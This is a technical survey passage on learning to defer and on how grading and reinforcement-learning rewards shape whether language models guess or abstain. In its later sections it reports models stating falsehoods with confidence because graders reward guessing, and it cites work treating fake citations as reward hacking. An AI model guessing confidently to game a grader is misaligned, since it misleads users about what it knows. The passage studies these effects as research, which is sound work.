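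Cao and colleagues also prove that the system's excess error over the best possible is at most √(2ε), where ε is the excess surrogate loss. The same limit applies to the classifier's excess error if it has to answer every case. This helps when the expert is unavailable, because a system can follow the ideal deferral rule even if its classifier is inaccurate on the cases it hands over. But the limit is loose, since guaranteeing an excess error of at most one percentage point requires an ε of at most 0.00005.

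### Training together or in stages

An engineer can also estimate p and a with two separate models and compare the estimates. This also gives the ideal rule if the models are flexible enough and the data unlimited. Mozannar and Sontag argue for joint training because it lets a limited classifier specialize. In their example, the cases form two groups, the expert is perfect on the larger one, and the classifier can only draw a straight boundary. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and may fit neither well, while a jointly trained one can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one. In 200 simulations of this setup, joint training beat the separate models by an average of 6.4 percentage points, but only with α = 0, which removes the label term on every example the expert got right. With the consistent loss, it only matched them.

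Joint training also helped when data were scarce. With 2,000 CIFAR-10 training images and an expert who knew five classes, the joint system was right on 70.1% of test images and the separate models on 62.3%. The joint system kept more cases as its classifier improved, with coverage rising from 26% after training on 1,000 images to 71% after training on all 50,000. The separate models' coverage stayed between 66% and 75%, even though at 1,000 images they were right on only half of the cases they kept.

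The joint system isn't always the better choice, even when its overall accuracy is higher. In another test, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average human annotator, who was right on 95.2% of images. They had the annotator's answers for only 5,000 training images, so they trained a model to predict the annotator's mistakes and used it to fill in the rest.

| Training | System accuracy | Coverage |
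|---|---|---|
| Joint, with predicted annotator mistakes | 96.3% | 51.7% |
| Classifier first, then fine-tuned to defer | 96.0% | 60.8% |
| Separate estimates | 95.1% | 79.5% |

The joint system makes 1.2 fewer errors per 100 images than the separate models but sends roughly 28 more images to the annotator. If asking the annotator costs more than about 4% as much as an error, the separate models are cheaper overall. None of these systems was trained with a fee for asking.

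Joint training can also produce a system that never defers. Mozannar and Sontag adapted the loss of Madras and colleagues to ten classes, and the resulting system almost never deferred to an expert who knew seven classes or fewer. As the network memorized its training images, its own loss on them fell toward zero. The expert's loss stayed near zero on the images the expert got right and high on the others. Deferring could therefore barely reduce the loss on any training image, even though the network still made mistakes on new ones. Mozannar and Sontag suggest training the classifier and the rejector on different data as a possible remedy.

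In two-stage training, the engineer freezes the finished classifier and trains only the rejector. *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral* (2024) gives the practical reason, which is that retraining a predictor is often too expensive or slow. The frozen classifier becomes one more candidate alongside the expert, and the rejector chooses between them. A suitable surrogate is

−I(h(x) = y) · log s₀ − I(m = y) · log s₁,

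where s₀ is the share for keeping the case and s₁ the share for deferring. If the frozen classifier is right with probability 0.6 and the expert with probability 0.7, the ideal shares are 0.6/1.3 = 0.46 and 0.7/1.3 = 0.54, and the system defers. The rejector learns how often this particular classifier is right, including any weaknesses it has. That is what an honest decision requires, but the classifier can no longer specialize, and if the rejector learns from images the classifier has memorized, it too will overrate the classifier.

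Neither approach ensures that the combined system treats groups equally. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English as hateful or offensive than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When separate models decided which of the two should answer, the gap rose to 0.45. With joint training it was 0.29, still larger than for the classifier alone.

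### Several experts

With several experts, the system must also choose whom to ask. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022) extends both the softmax and the one-vs-all losses by adding one defer score per expert, and proves that both remain consistent. It also gives a method for choosing a group of experts to consult on one case.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, derived a more general family. Let c_j be the cost of deferring to expert j on an example, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let ℓ(k) be an ordinary classification loss that is low when option k has a high score. Their surrogate is

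ℓ(y) + (1 − c₁) · ℓ(defer to expert 1) + … + (1 − c_J) · ℓ(defer to expert J).

The cost can combine an expert's errors with a fee, so the same pool can include a nurse with a low fee and a specialist with a high one. With one expert, no fee and the logistic loss, the formula is the same as Mozannar and Sontag's.

Suppose a second expert, who is right with probability 0.8, joins the earlier example. The coefficients now sum to 1 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.5. The labels get shares of 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04, and the experts get 0.28 and 0.32, so the system correctly picks the second expert. But the top label's lead over the next label shrinks from 0.18 to 0.12. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) identifies this flattening as a reason adding capable experts can make the trained system worse.

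Under the softmax loss, an error in one expert's share can also distort another expert's estimated reliability. Dividing an expert's share by the total share of the labels gives that expert's estimated chance of being correct, here 0.28/0.40 = 0.7 and 0.32/0.40 = 0.8. If training wrongly moves 0.10 from the labels to the second expert, the estimates become 0.93 and 1.4. The first expert's estimate is now wrong even though that expert's share is unchanged. Verma and colleagues prove that errors spread this way under the softmax loss but not under one-vs-all, although each loss had some advantages in their experiments.

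Mao, Mohri and Zhong added a stronger kind of guarantee. Unlike Bayes consistency, their bound applies to the limited family of models an engineer actually uses, and it holds before training has reached the minimum. If the family can reach the lowest possible surrogate loss, then for the logistic loss with J experts the excess deferral loss is at most

√2 · (J + 1) · √ε,

where ε is again the excess surrogate loss. With ε = 0.0002, the limit is 0.04 for one expert and 0.22 for ten.

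*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) avoids the factor J + 1 by estimating the label probabilities and each expert's accuracy separately, then comparing them. The total loss is the sum of the estimation errors for the labels and for each expert. If each expert's term has a weight of at least 1/4, the limit becomes 2√2 · √ε for any number of experts, the same as the earlier limit for one expert. More experts still mean more quantities to learn, so ε may be harder to reduce, but an error about one expert no longer distorts the estimate for another.

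The earlier multi-expert losses also lacked realizable consistency, the guarantee that training finds an error-free system if the chosen family contains one. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) constructed losses with this property for both joint and two-stage training, using costs based on the experts' errors. They proved that one of the joint-training losses is also Bayes-consistent and has a bound for limited families, but this loss uses the mean absolute error, which makes neural networks hard to train. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) calls their work the most general consistency analysis of learning to defer so far. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) adds the first bound of this type for a surrogate in which mistakes have different costs.

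### Experts who change over time

All of these theorems assume a fixed pool of experts and a finished set of training data. In a hospital, clinicians go off shift and get tired, and the system may never receive the answer another clinician would have given. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns from one case at a time under these conditions. In each round, it receives an input and a list of available experts, then answers or defers. The only feedback it gets is whether the chosen answer was right and what the choice cost.

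To learn about options it rarely picks, the algorithm sometimes chooses at random among all the labels and available experts. It gives more weight to the results of unlikely choices so that its estimate of the loss is correct on average. In the basic version, the probability of a random choice in round t is t^(−1/3), capped at 1/2, which is 10% in round 1,000 and 1% in round 1,000,000. By design, these choices don't depend on who is most likely to be right, and some of them give a patient a randomly chosen label.

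Dang and colleagues measure success by regret, the total expected loss beyond that of the best fixed rule in the family. They prove that expected regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(2/3). The average excess loss per case therefore shrinks toward zero, and halving the bound on it takes eight times as many cases. The theorem covers only linear models and assumes that one model in the family can achieve the lowest surrogate loss in every round. The experts' accuracy may drift, but the model's inputs must include whatever it needs to follow the drift, such as the time.

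Under a further condition, the regret grows only as √T, so four times as many cases are enough to halve the bound. The condition is that in every round one option, either a label or an available expert, has an ideal share of at least 1 − 1/√T. The label probabilities already sum to 1 before the experts' weights are added, so no expert can have a share above 1/2. The dominant option must therefore be a label that is almost certainly correct, and every available expert must be almost worthless on that case. The faster rate thus applies only when there is hardly ever a reason to defer. With T = 10,000, for example, the experts' combined weight can be at most about 0.01.

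Dang and colleagues also tested a variant of the algorithm on 100,000 news stories in four categories. Each of three simulated experts initially knew two of the categories and guessed on the others, and their knowledge and availability changed during the run. The system continued to send stories mostly to experts who could classify them correctly. The variant updated the model with a different rule from the one in the theorems, so the regret bounds do not apply to this result.

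## What the consistency proofs do not cover

A proof of Bayes consistency assumes that the engineer has unlimited data and minimizes the surrogate over all possible functions. In practice, the engineer picks a family of models, such as linear classifiers or neural networks of a certain size, and fits one of them to a finite set of cases and expert answers. A system trained with a provably consistent loss can therefore still answer or defer at the wrong times.

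### When the family of models is limited

In *Who Should Predict?* (2023), Mozannar, Lang and colleagues construct an example in which training with Mozannar and Sontag's consistent loss fails to find a perfect system, even though one exists. The example has three labels and four kinds of case, and the models are very restricted. Each of the four options (the three labels and deferring) gets a raised score on just one kind of case and a score of zero on the others. Training can choose which kind goes with each option and how high the raised score is.

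| Kind of case | Share of cases | True label | Expert | Raised in the perfect system | Raised in the rival system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/8 | 0 | right | defer | defer and label 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 1 | wrong | label 1 | label 1 |
| C | 1/8 | 0 | wrong | label 0 | nothing |
| D | 1/4 | 2 | wrong | label 2 | label 2 |

The perfect system makes no errors, while the rival has to guess on C. But the consistent loss contains a term for the true label even on cases that the system defers, so the perfect system's low score for label 0 on A, the most common kind of case, adds a lot to its loss. Its loss is at least 1.22 however high the raised score is, while the rival's loss approaches 0.69 as the raised score grows. Minimizing the loss within this family therefore produces a system that guesses on one case in eight. If all possible functions were available, label 0 could have a high score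 on both A and C, and the conflict would disappear.

The consistency proofs do not establish realizable H-consistency, where H is the family of models. A surrogate has this property if, whenever some system in H has zero deferral loss, every system in H that minimizes the surrogate also has zero deferral loss. Bayes consistency, which covers every distribution of cases but only the family of all functions, neither implies this property nor follows from it. Realizable H-consistency applies to limited families, but only on problems that some member of the family solves perfectly.

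Even when a perfect system exists, finding it may take too much computation. Mozannar and colleagues study problems with two labels in which the classifier and the rejector are both linear, meaning that each splits the cases along a straight boundary. Without a rejector, linear programming quickly finds a perfect linear classifier if there is one. With a rejector, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error even slightly below 1/2, the error of a coin toss, unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

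The proof turns a known hard problem, finding two linear conditions that together determine a label, into a deferral problem. Suppose the label is 1 only when both conditions hold, and the expert always answers 0. A perfect system defers when the second condition fails and otherwise classifies using the first. An algorithm that found this system would therefore also have found the two conditions.

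Mozannar and colleagues nevertheless give an exact algorithm for problems of moderate size. For each training case, let t be 1 if the classifier is wrong and r be 1 if the system defers, with each 0 otherwise. The classifier's mistake counts only when the system keeps the case, so it contributes (1 − r) · t to the error. A linear program cannot contain that product, but when t and r are 0 or 1, the product equals max(0, t − r), which linear constraints can express. A commercial solver can then find the linear classifier and linear deferral rule that together make the fewest training errors. The engineer can also cap the share of deferred cases or require equal error rates across groups. The running time grows with the number of examples, and the classifier and deferral rule may overfit them.

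For larger problems they propose a new surrogate,

−2 log₂(s_y + I(m = y) · s⊥).

When the expert is right, the loss depends only on the combined share the network gives to the true label and to deferring, so deferring adds no loss. In the example with four kinds of case, the perfect system's loss now falls to zero as the raised score grows, while the rival's stays above 0.5. The surrogate is realizable H-consistent for any model family in which multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant gives another model in the family, as is true of linear models and common neural networks.

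This surrogate isn't convex. A convex loss with the same guarantee would give an efficient solution to the hard problem. The theorem describes the minimum of the loss, which gradient descent may not reach. In the linear experiments with a perfect pair, gradient descent did reach zero training error.

The table compares the accuracy of the whole system, including the expert's answers, under four methods. "Separate estimates" means one model for the labels and another for the expert's mistakes. The last method ignores the expert's accuracy on individual cases and uses a cut-off on the classifier's confidence.

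| Data | New surrogate | Mozannar and Sontag's loss | Separate estimates | Confidence cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, perfect linear pair exists | 97.9% | 89.1% | 91.8% | 88.2% |
| Synthetic, no perfect pair | 87.9% | 82.8% | 83.6% | 79.7% |
| Hate speech | 92.4% | 91.3% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | 91.3% | 90.8% | 90.5% | 89.9% |
| Heavily distorted photographs | 75.5% | 70.7% | 74.3% | 75.6% |

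The new surrogate has a large advantage on synthetic data but little or none on real data, where a plain confidence cut-off sometimes does as well. The version in the table includes an extra term that trains the classifier on deferred cases, with a weight tuned on validation data, and this term removes the guarantee. The guarantee is also not enough to make a loss useful. The older loss of Madras and colleagues is realizable H-consistent too, and it reached 99.2% on the first dataset. On CIFAR-10, with an expert who knew five of the ten classes, it reached only 55.0%, compared with 79.5% for the new surrogate.

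### Combining the guarantees

Mozannar and colleagues could not determine whether their surrogate was also Bayes-consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is. They start by rewriting the deferral loss. If d is the cost of deferring on one example, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the loss equals

d · I(the output is not y) + (1 − d) · I(the output is neither y nor "defer").

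A correct answer makes both terms zero, deferring leaves d, and a wrong answer gives d + (1 − d) = 1. Replacing each indicator with a smooth function gives the surrogate

−d · log s_y − (1 − d) · log(s_y + s⊥).

If d is 0 when the expert is right and 1 when the expert is wrong, this is the surrogate of Mozannar and colleagues up to a constant factor.

The proof for the logarithm does not extend to a cost that includes a fee. Replacing −log of each share with 1 minus the share gives a loss that has both guarantees for any cost, but this loss is the mean absolute error, which is hard to train with. A fee also limits what realizable H-consistency guarantees, because every deferral then adds to the loss and only a system that never defers can have a loss of zero.

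Realizable H-consistency and Bayes consistency both concern the minimum of the surrogate. The bounds for limited families described earlier, called H-consistency bounds, also cover a system that training has only brought close to it. For the logarithmic loss without a fee, the bound is

excess deferral loss + G₁ ≤ √(2 · (excess surrogate loss + G₂)).

Each excess is measured against the best member of H. G₁ and G₂ are the minimizability gaps of the two losses. A minimizability gap is the lowest average loss that a single member of H can achieve minus the average of the lowest losses that H can achieve on each case separately. If both gaps are zero, the bound has the same form as the one for the repaired softmax loss.

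The gaps explain why such a bound doesn't rule out the failure in the example. Under Mozannar and Sontag's loss, choosing the best scores for each kind of case separately would give an average loss of 0.52, but no model in the family gets below 0.69 because none can use the best scores for A and C at once. The gap of 0.17 remains even if training minimizes the surrogate perfectly, so a bound that includes it cannot guarantee zero error. An H-consistency bound implies realizable H-consistency in ordinary classification but, as Mao, Mohri and Zhong point out, not in deferral.

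The square root makes these limits loose, but in 2025 Mao and colleagues showed that they tighten as close calls, where the best option is only slightly better than the next best, become rarer. The bound then moves from a square root toward a linear function. Leaving out constants, an excess surrogate loss of 0.0001 limits the excess error to 0.01 under the square-root bound and to 0.0001 under a linear one.

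These guarantees do not determine how often a system defers when it and the expert are about equally likely to be right. On CIFAR-10 images with recorded human answers, Mao, Mohri and Zhong compared six losses. System accuracy ranged only from 96.3% to 96.8%, but coverage, the share of images the system answered itself, ranged from 64% to 77%. In a 2025 test on house numbers with two simulated experts, a system trained with one of the earlier losses reached 95.8% accuracy and answered 79% of the images itself, while one trained with the new loss reached 96.1% and answered 27%. None of these losses included a fee for deferring. Under such a loss, deferring adds no loss when the system and the expert are both certain to be right, so a system can defer on many cases it would get right without violating any of the theorems.

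### How a fee weakens the classifier

The obvious way to discourage needless deferral is to charge for it. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found that doing this inside the joint losses makes the classifier worse. They write the general softmax loss with a fee c as

−log s_y − c · (log s₁ + … + log s_K) − I(m = y) · log s⊥.

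The middle term rewards a larger share for every label, including the wrong ones. This is label smoothing, which spreads some of the training target over all the labels. A small amount can help a classifier, but here the amount depends on the fee and the number of labels.

Suppose the expert is certain to be wrong on an input. The ideal share for label k is then

s_k = (η_k + c)/(1 + K · c).

With a fee of 0.1, ten labels and certainty about the true label, the ideal share is 0.55 for the true label and 0.05 for each of the others. With 100 labels, these shares shrink to 0.10 and 0.009. If the true label instead has a probability of 0.6 and one rival has 0.4, their ideal shares with 100 labels are 0.064 and 0.045. The true label still has the larger share, so the loss is still consistent, but a network trained on limited data can easily rank the two in the wrong order. The original loss of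 Mozannar and Sontag avoids the smoothing only on examples the expert gets right. The one-vs-all loss has a similar problem when it includes a fee.

Narasimhan and colleagues observed the effect with a small network that could defer to a larger one on CIFAR-100. As the fee rose, the small network's accuracy fell sharply even on its own training images, although a higher fee is supposed to make the system rely more on that network. In their image tests with high fees, the jointly trained systems did much worse than the small network trained normally and used alone.

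Their remedy is to train without the fee and bring it in afterwards. In the simpler version, the network learns the label probabilities and the expert's chance of error. The system then answers when

1 − (probability of the top label) < (expert's chance of error) + c.

This is the ideal deferral rule with estimates in place of the true chances. An engineer can change the fee at any time without retraining or harming the classifier.

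The result depends on how accurate the two estimates are. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that, with a fee of c, the excess loss is at most (1 + c) times the average error in the label probabilities, summed over the labels, plus twice the average error in the estimated chance that the expert is wrong. With a fee of 0.15 and average errors of 0.04 and 0.02, the limit is 1.15 · 0.04 + 2 · 0.02 = 0.086.

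In the other version, the engineer freezes the classifier and trains a new rejector with the fee included. The ideal rejector divides the classifier's chance of error by the sum of that chance, the expert's chance of error and the fee, and defers when the result is above 1/2. If the classifier's chance of error is 0.4, the expert's is 0.3 and the fee is 0.15, the result is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3 + 0.15) = 0.47, so the system answers. This version did better than the simpler version on a synthetic problem where a linear classifier could not represent the label probabilities. The simpler version did slightly better on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Both beat the joint losses at most deferral rates, most clearly when the system deferred few cases.

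For joint training with a fee, *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proposes a loss that reduces the smoothing and remains consistent. But the 2026 paper *When More Experts Hurt* shows that this loss does not fix the flattening that several experts cause even without a fee. One of its experiments added simulated experts to an ImageNet classifier one at a time. Each expert was right on 85% of the images of five dog breeds and 75% of the images of other dogs, and guessed on everything else. Every new expert raised the accuracy that an ideal system could reach, but the trained system got worse as the pool grew.

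For each training example, that paper's solution includes in the loss only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right. Using the highest-scoring expert overall would make the loss jump whenever the top score passed from an expert who was right to one who was wrong. Restricting the choice to correct experts removes the jumps, and the resulting loss is still consistent.

### The expert on record

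With all of these losses, the system learns about the expert from recorded answers. The theorems assume that the expert is a fixed predictor and that future cases and answers come from the same distribution as the records. In the hate-speech and X-ray tests, Mozannar and colleagues created the "expert" by picking one of several annotators at random for each case. The system therefore learned the reliability of a mixture of people, which may differ from the reliability of the person on duty.

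Recorded answers are also expensive. Most earlier work assumes that a human prediction exists for every case, which *Semi-supervised Learning to Defer Algorithm for Lung Disease Diagnosis* (Chen, Jin and Wang, 2024) calls unrealistic. An engineer can fill in the missing answers with a model of the expert's mistakes, as Mozannar and Sontag did, but the system's deferrals then depend on that model too.

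Learning when to defer is also harder when the expert is good, because the records contain few mistakes to learn from. Mozannar and colleagues give a bound on how far the exact algorithm's error on new cases can exceed its training error. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples the expert got wrong. With 10,000 examples and an expert who errs on 5% of them, only 500 count. At 95% confidence, one term of the bound alone is then about 0.86, so the bound barely limits the real error. Such bounds are usually pessimistic, but a hospital could not use this one to show that its records are sufficient.

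If the expert is replaced, a system can keep following the rule that was ideal for the previous one. Suppose it learned that the expert is right with probability 0.7 on a certain input, and its own top label is right with probability 0.6. It will still defer when a new expert is right with probability only 0.5, so the expected error on that input will be 0.5 instead of the 0.4 it would get by using its own label. If the system stores the two estimates separately, as in the simpler remedy for fees, the engineer can update the expert's estimate without changing the classifier, but this requires answers from the new expert. Mao and colleagues leave experts absent from the training data to future work, and point to a 2024 study of that problem by Tailor and colleagues. The same expert may also answer differently once a program chooses her cases.

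A change in the mix of cases can matter even if the expert and the correct labels stay the same. When all possible functions are available, the ideal decision on one input does not depend on how common other inputs are, but a limited family may have to accept a higher loss on some cases to lower it on others. In the example with four kinds of case, suppose A made up only 10% of cases and B, C and D 30% each. The perfect system's lowest loss under Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate would then be 0.44, and no other arrangement of the raised scores would get below 0.48, so the same training would now find the perfect system. A hospital that trains on one population and deploys in another may therefore have a rejector that suits only the first population.

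### What consistency means for honesty

A consistency proof shows that if training reached the minimum of the loss over all possible functions, and the expert and the cases stayed the same, the system would answer and defer optimally under the costs written into the loss. It does not show that training reaches that minimum, and language models can fail to reach it because the training signal for answering fades.

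A consistency proof also cannot show that the costs in the loss are accurate. The basic deferral loss counts a missed tumor and a false alarm as one error each. If a hospital leaves the fee for a radiologist's time out of the loss, the system will defer some cases that it should have answered given the hospital's real costs, even though each decision is correct under the loss.

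## How grading teaches language models to guess or to abstain

Whoever grades a language model's answers decides how much to penalize an error or an abstention. Most graders give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why models still state falsehoods with confidence. Their argument is mainly about public tests, but developers use similar grading in training, where researchers can change the reward and measure the effect on abstention.

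### Why guessing starts and why it lasts

Guessing begins in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that closely matches this text will produce some falsehoods even if the text contains none. They show that a model's error rate in writing statements is at least roughly twice its error rate in the easier task of sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Sorting is hard when facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, which can't be worked out from a person's name. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

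*Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a model can avoid these errors by abstaining. Later training could teach it to do so, but the public tests that developers use to choose among models rarely reward abstention. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that only WildBench gives any credit for it. WildBench uses a model to grade replies to real users on a 10-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user gets a 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors gets a 5 or 6, so even on WildBench a guess may score higher than "I don't know".

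They also ran two of OpenAI's smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with and without an instruction to make a best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

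Without the instruction to guess, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. With a penalty of 0.09 points per error, GPT-5-mini would score higher. When GPT-5-mini was told to guess, its abstention rate fell by 61.7 percentage points, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points. About 9% of the extra answers were right, so the model had missed few correct answers by abstaining.

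### Tests that state the penalty

Kalai and colleagues call a test "open-rubric" if each question comes with its scoring rule. Such a test can check whether a model becomes more cautious as the penalty for errors increases. Including the rule also removes an excuse for guessing, since without it a model has no basis for choosing how cautious to be.

They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time, adding a simple method for reducing errors in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Each cell below shows the model's average score without this check, then with it.

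| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who went by accuracy would reject it, even though it raises every score when the penalty is 1. Without the check, stating the rule still raises GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18, which means the model can adjust its caution when told the rule. With one exception, the models abstain more each time the stated threshold rises, but not enough to avoid the negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9.

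Kalai and colleagues also tested the check with a stated penalty of zero, but for that condition they changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. They report a gain of one or two points out of 100 and take it as evidence that open-rubric tests always encourage developers to adopt the check. Because the model could not abstain, the gain does not show whether the check improves abstention.

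They acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so ordinary tests are closer to everyday use. A model could respond correctly to every stated penalty and still misjudge how much an error matters to a user who states none.

The closest thing to a published objection is a mild one in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which points out that Kalai and colleagues blame both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess but don't separate the two by experiment. The paper describes its work as a complement to theirs. It compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model's ability is about the same on both, but the honest reply differs.

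Kalai and colleagues show that tests reward guessing, but not that this reward made the models guess. Training experiments can show whether it did, because they start from the same model and change only the reward.

### Training on correctness alone

In reinforcement learning, a model answers each question several times, a program grades each answer with a reward, and training makes the better-graded answers more likely. A common version, group relative policy optimization, takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average reward for the group of answers to the same question, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes the answer more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

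Suppose a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, and a model gives one right answer, one wrong answer and two abstentions. Subtracting the average reward of 0.25 and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer +1.73 and the other three replies −0.58 each, so training discourages each abstention as strongly as the error. If none of the four replies is right, all the rewards are equal and nothing changes. This grading can therefore favor right answers over abstentions, but it never favors abstentions over wrong answers.

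In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran this training on two small open models, using a set of factual questions called NaturalQuestions. The first row for each model shows its results before training, with instructions that allowed it to abstain.

| Model | Stage | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | before | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | after | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
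| Qwen2.5 7B | before | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | after | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |

Both models also stopped abstaining on three datasets they were not trained on. The damage depended on how often the model had abstained before training. Llama had rarely abstained, and it made fewer errors after training than before. Qwen gained 14 right answers per 100 questions but also 18.5 wrong ones, so with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer it would have scored higher without this training.

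Other work found the same effect on questions that have no good answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions with flaws such as false premises or missing information, and found that training for reasoning reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) found that standard reinforcement learning could reduce by more than 80% the rate at which models declined math problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. Making such problems 10% of the training data restored much of the models' tendency to decline them, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

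Instructions alone may not stop models from guessing. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models questions from grade-school math, medical exams and graduate-level science. They told the models that they could abstain and that the penalty for an error was 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and neither rate changed much as the penalty grew. With a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong averages 0.9 − 0.1 · 100 = −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains scores 0.

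This result is less encouraging than that of Kalai and colleagues, whose four models did become more cautious. The difference may come from the questions. SimpleQA tests obscure facts, and a model may detect more easily that it lacks a date than that it has made a mistake in a calculation.

### Giving abstention its own reward

The simplest remedy is a ternary reward, which has separate values for right answers, abstentions and errors. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used +1, 0 and −1. With one right answer, one wrong answer and two abstentions, the average reward is now 0, so training neither encourages nor discourages the abstentions. With three wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention gets +1.73 and each error gets −0.58. Training reinforces abstention whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group. It thus uses the model's success rate on a question to estimate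 its chance of being right, and applies a threshold of 0.5.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and supplied retrieved documents with each question.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Correctness only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with training on correctness alone, the ternary reward removed about 20 errors per 100 questions and lost fewer than 4 right answers. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the ternary reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the one trained on correctness alone was wrong nearly every time. But the same reward can also make a model abstain on almost every question.

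Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If a right answer scores 1, an error −1 and an abstention a, then answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p, the probability of being right, is greater than (1 + a)/2. The last three columns below show each trained model's score per 100 questions, with abstentions worth −0.5, 0 and 0.5.

| Abstention reward in training | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at −0.5 | Score at 0 | Score at 0.5 |
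|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 23.1 | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 25.2 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 17.9 | 34.7 | 51.6 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but their main measure, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention is worth half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 does best.

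The changes between rows also show how well the models learned their thresholds. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 added 9.7 abstentions per 100 questions and removed 6.1 right answers and 3.6 wrong ones. About 63% of the removed answers were right, which is between the two thresholds of 50% and 75%, as Chow's rule requires. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 1.1 right answers and 7.5 wrong ones. Only 13% of those answers were right, well below the 25% threshold for a reward of −0.5, so the model trained with that reward should have abstained on most of them. It also scores below the model trained with 0 in every column.

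Jha, Mahajan and colleagues also vary the abstention reward in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), but a model trained with any one value still learns a single threshold for abstaining.

### Learning one penalty or following any penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each value of λ, the penalty for an error, in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. Their first test used logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. When trained with λ = 0, a small Qwen model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. When trained with λ = 1, it got about 2% wrong and abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones.

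They then trained a larger Qwen model on competition math problems. The table gives results for three of its five versions, with scores per 100 problems under three penalties.

| λ in training | Right | Wrong | Score with λ = 0 | Score with λ = 1 | Score with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 88.6 | 77.2 | −25.4 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 87.6 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 62.9 | 60.1 | 35.4 |

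Each of these three models does best under the penalty it trained with. The model trained with λ = 10 abstains on about a third of the problems, and most of the answers it withholds would have been right. Abstaining that often is reasonable when one error cancels ten right answers, but it is wasteful when an error cancels only one.

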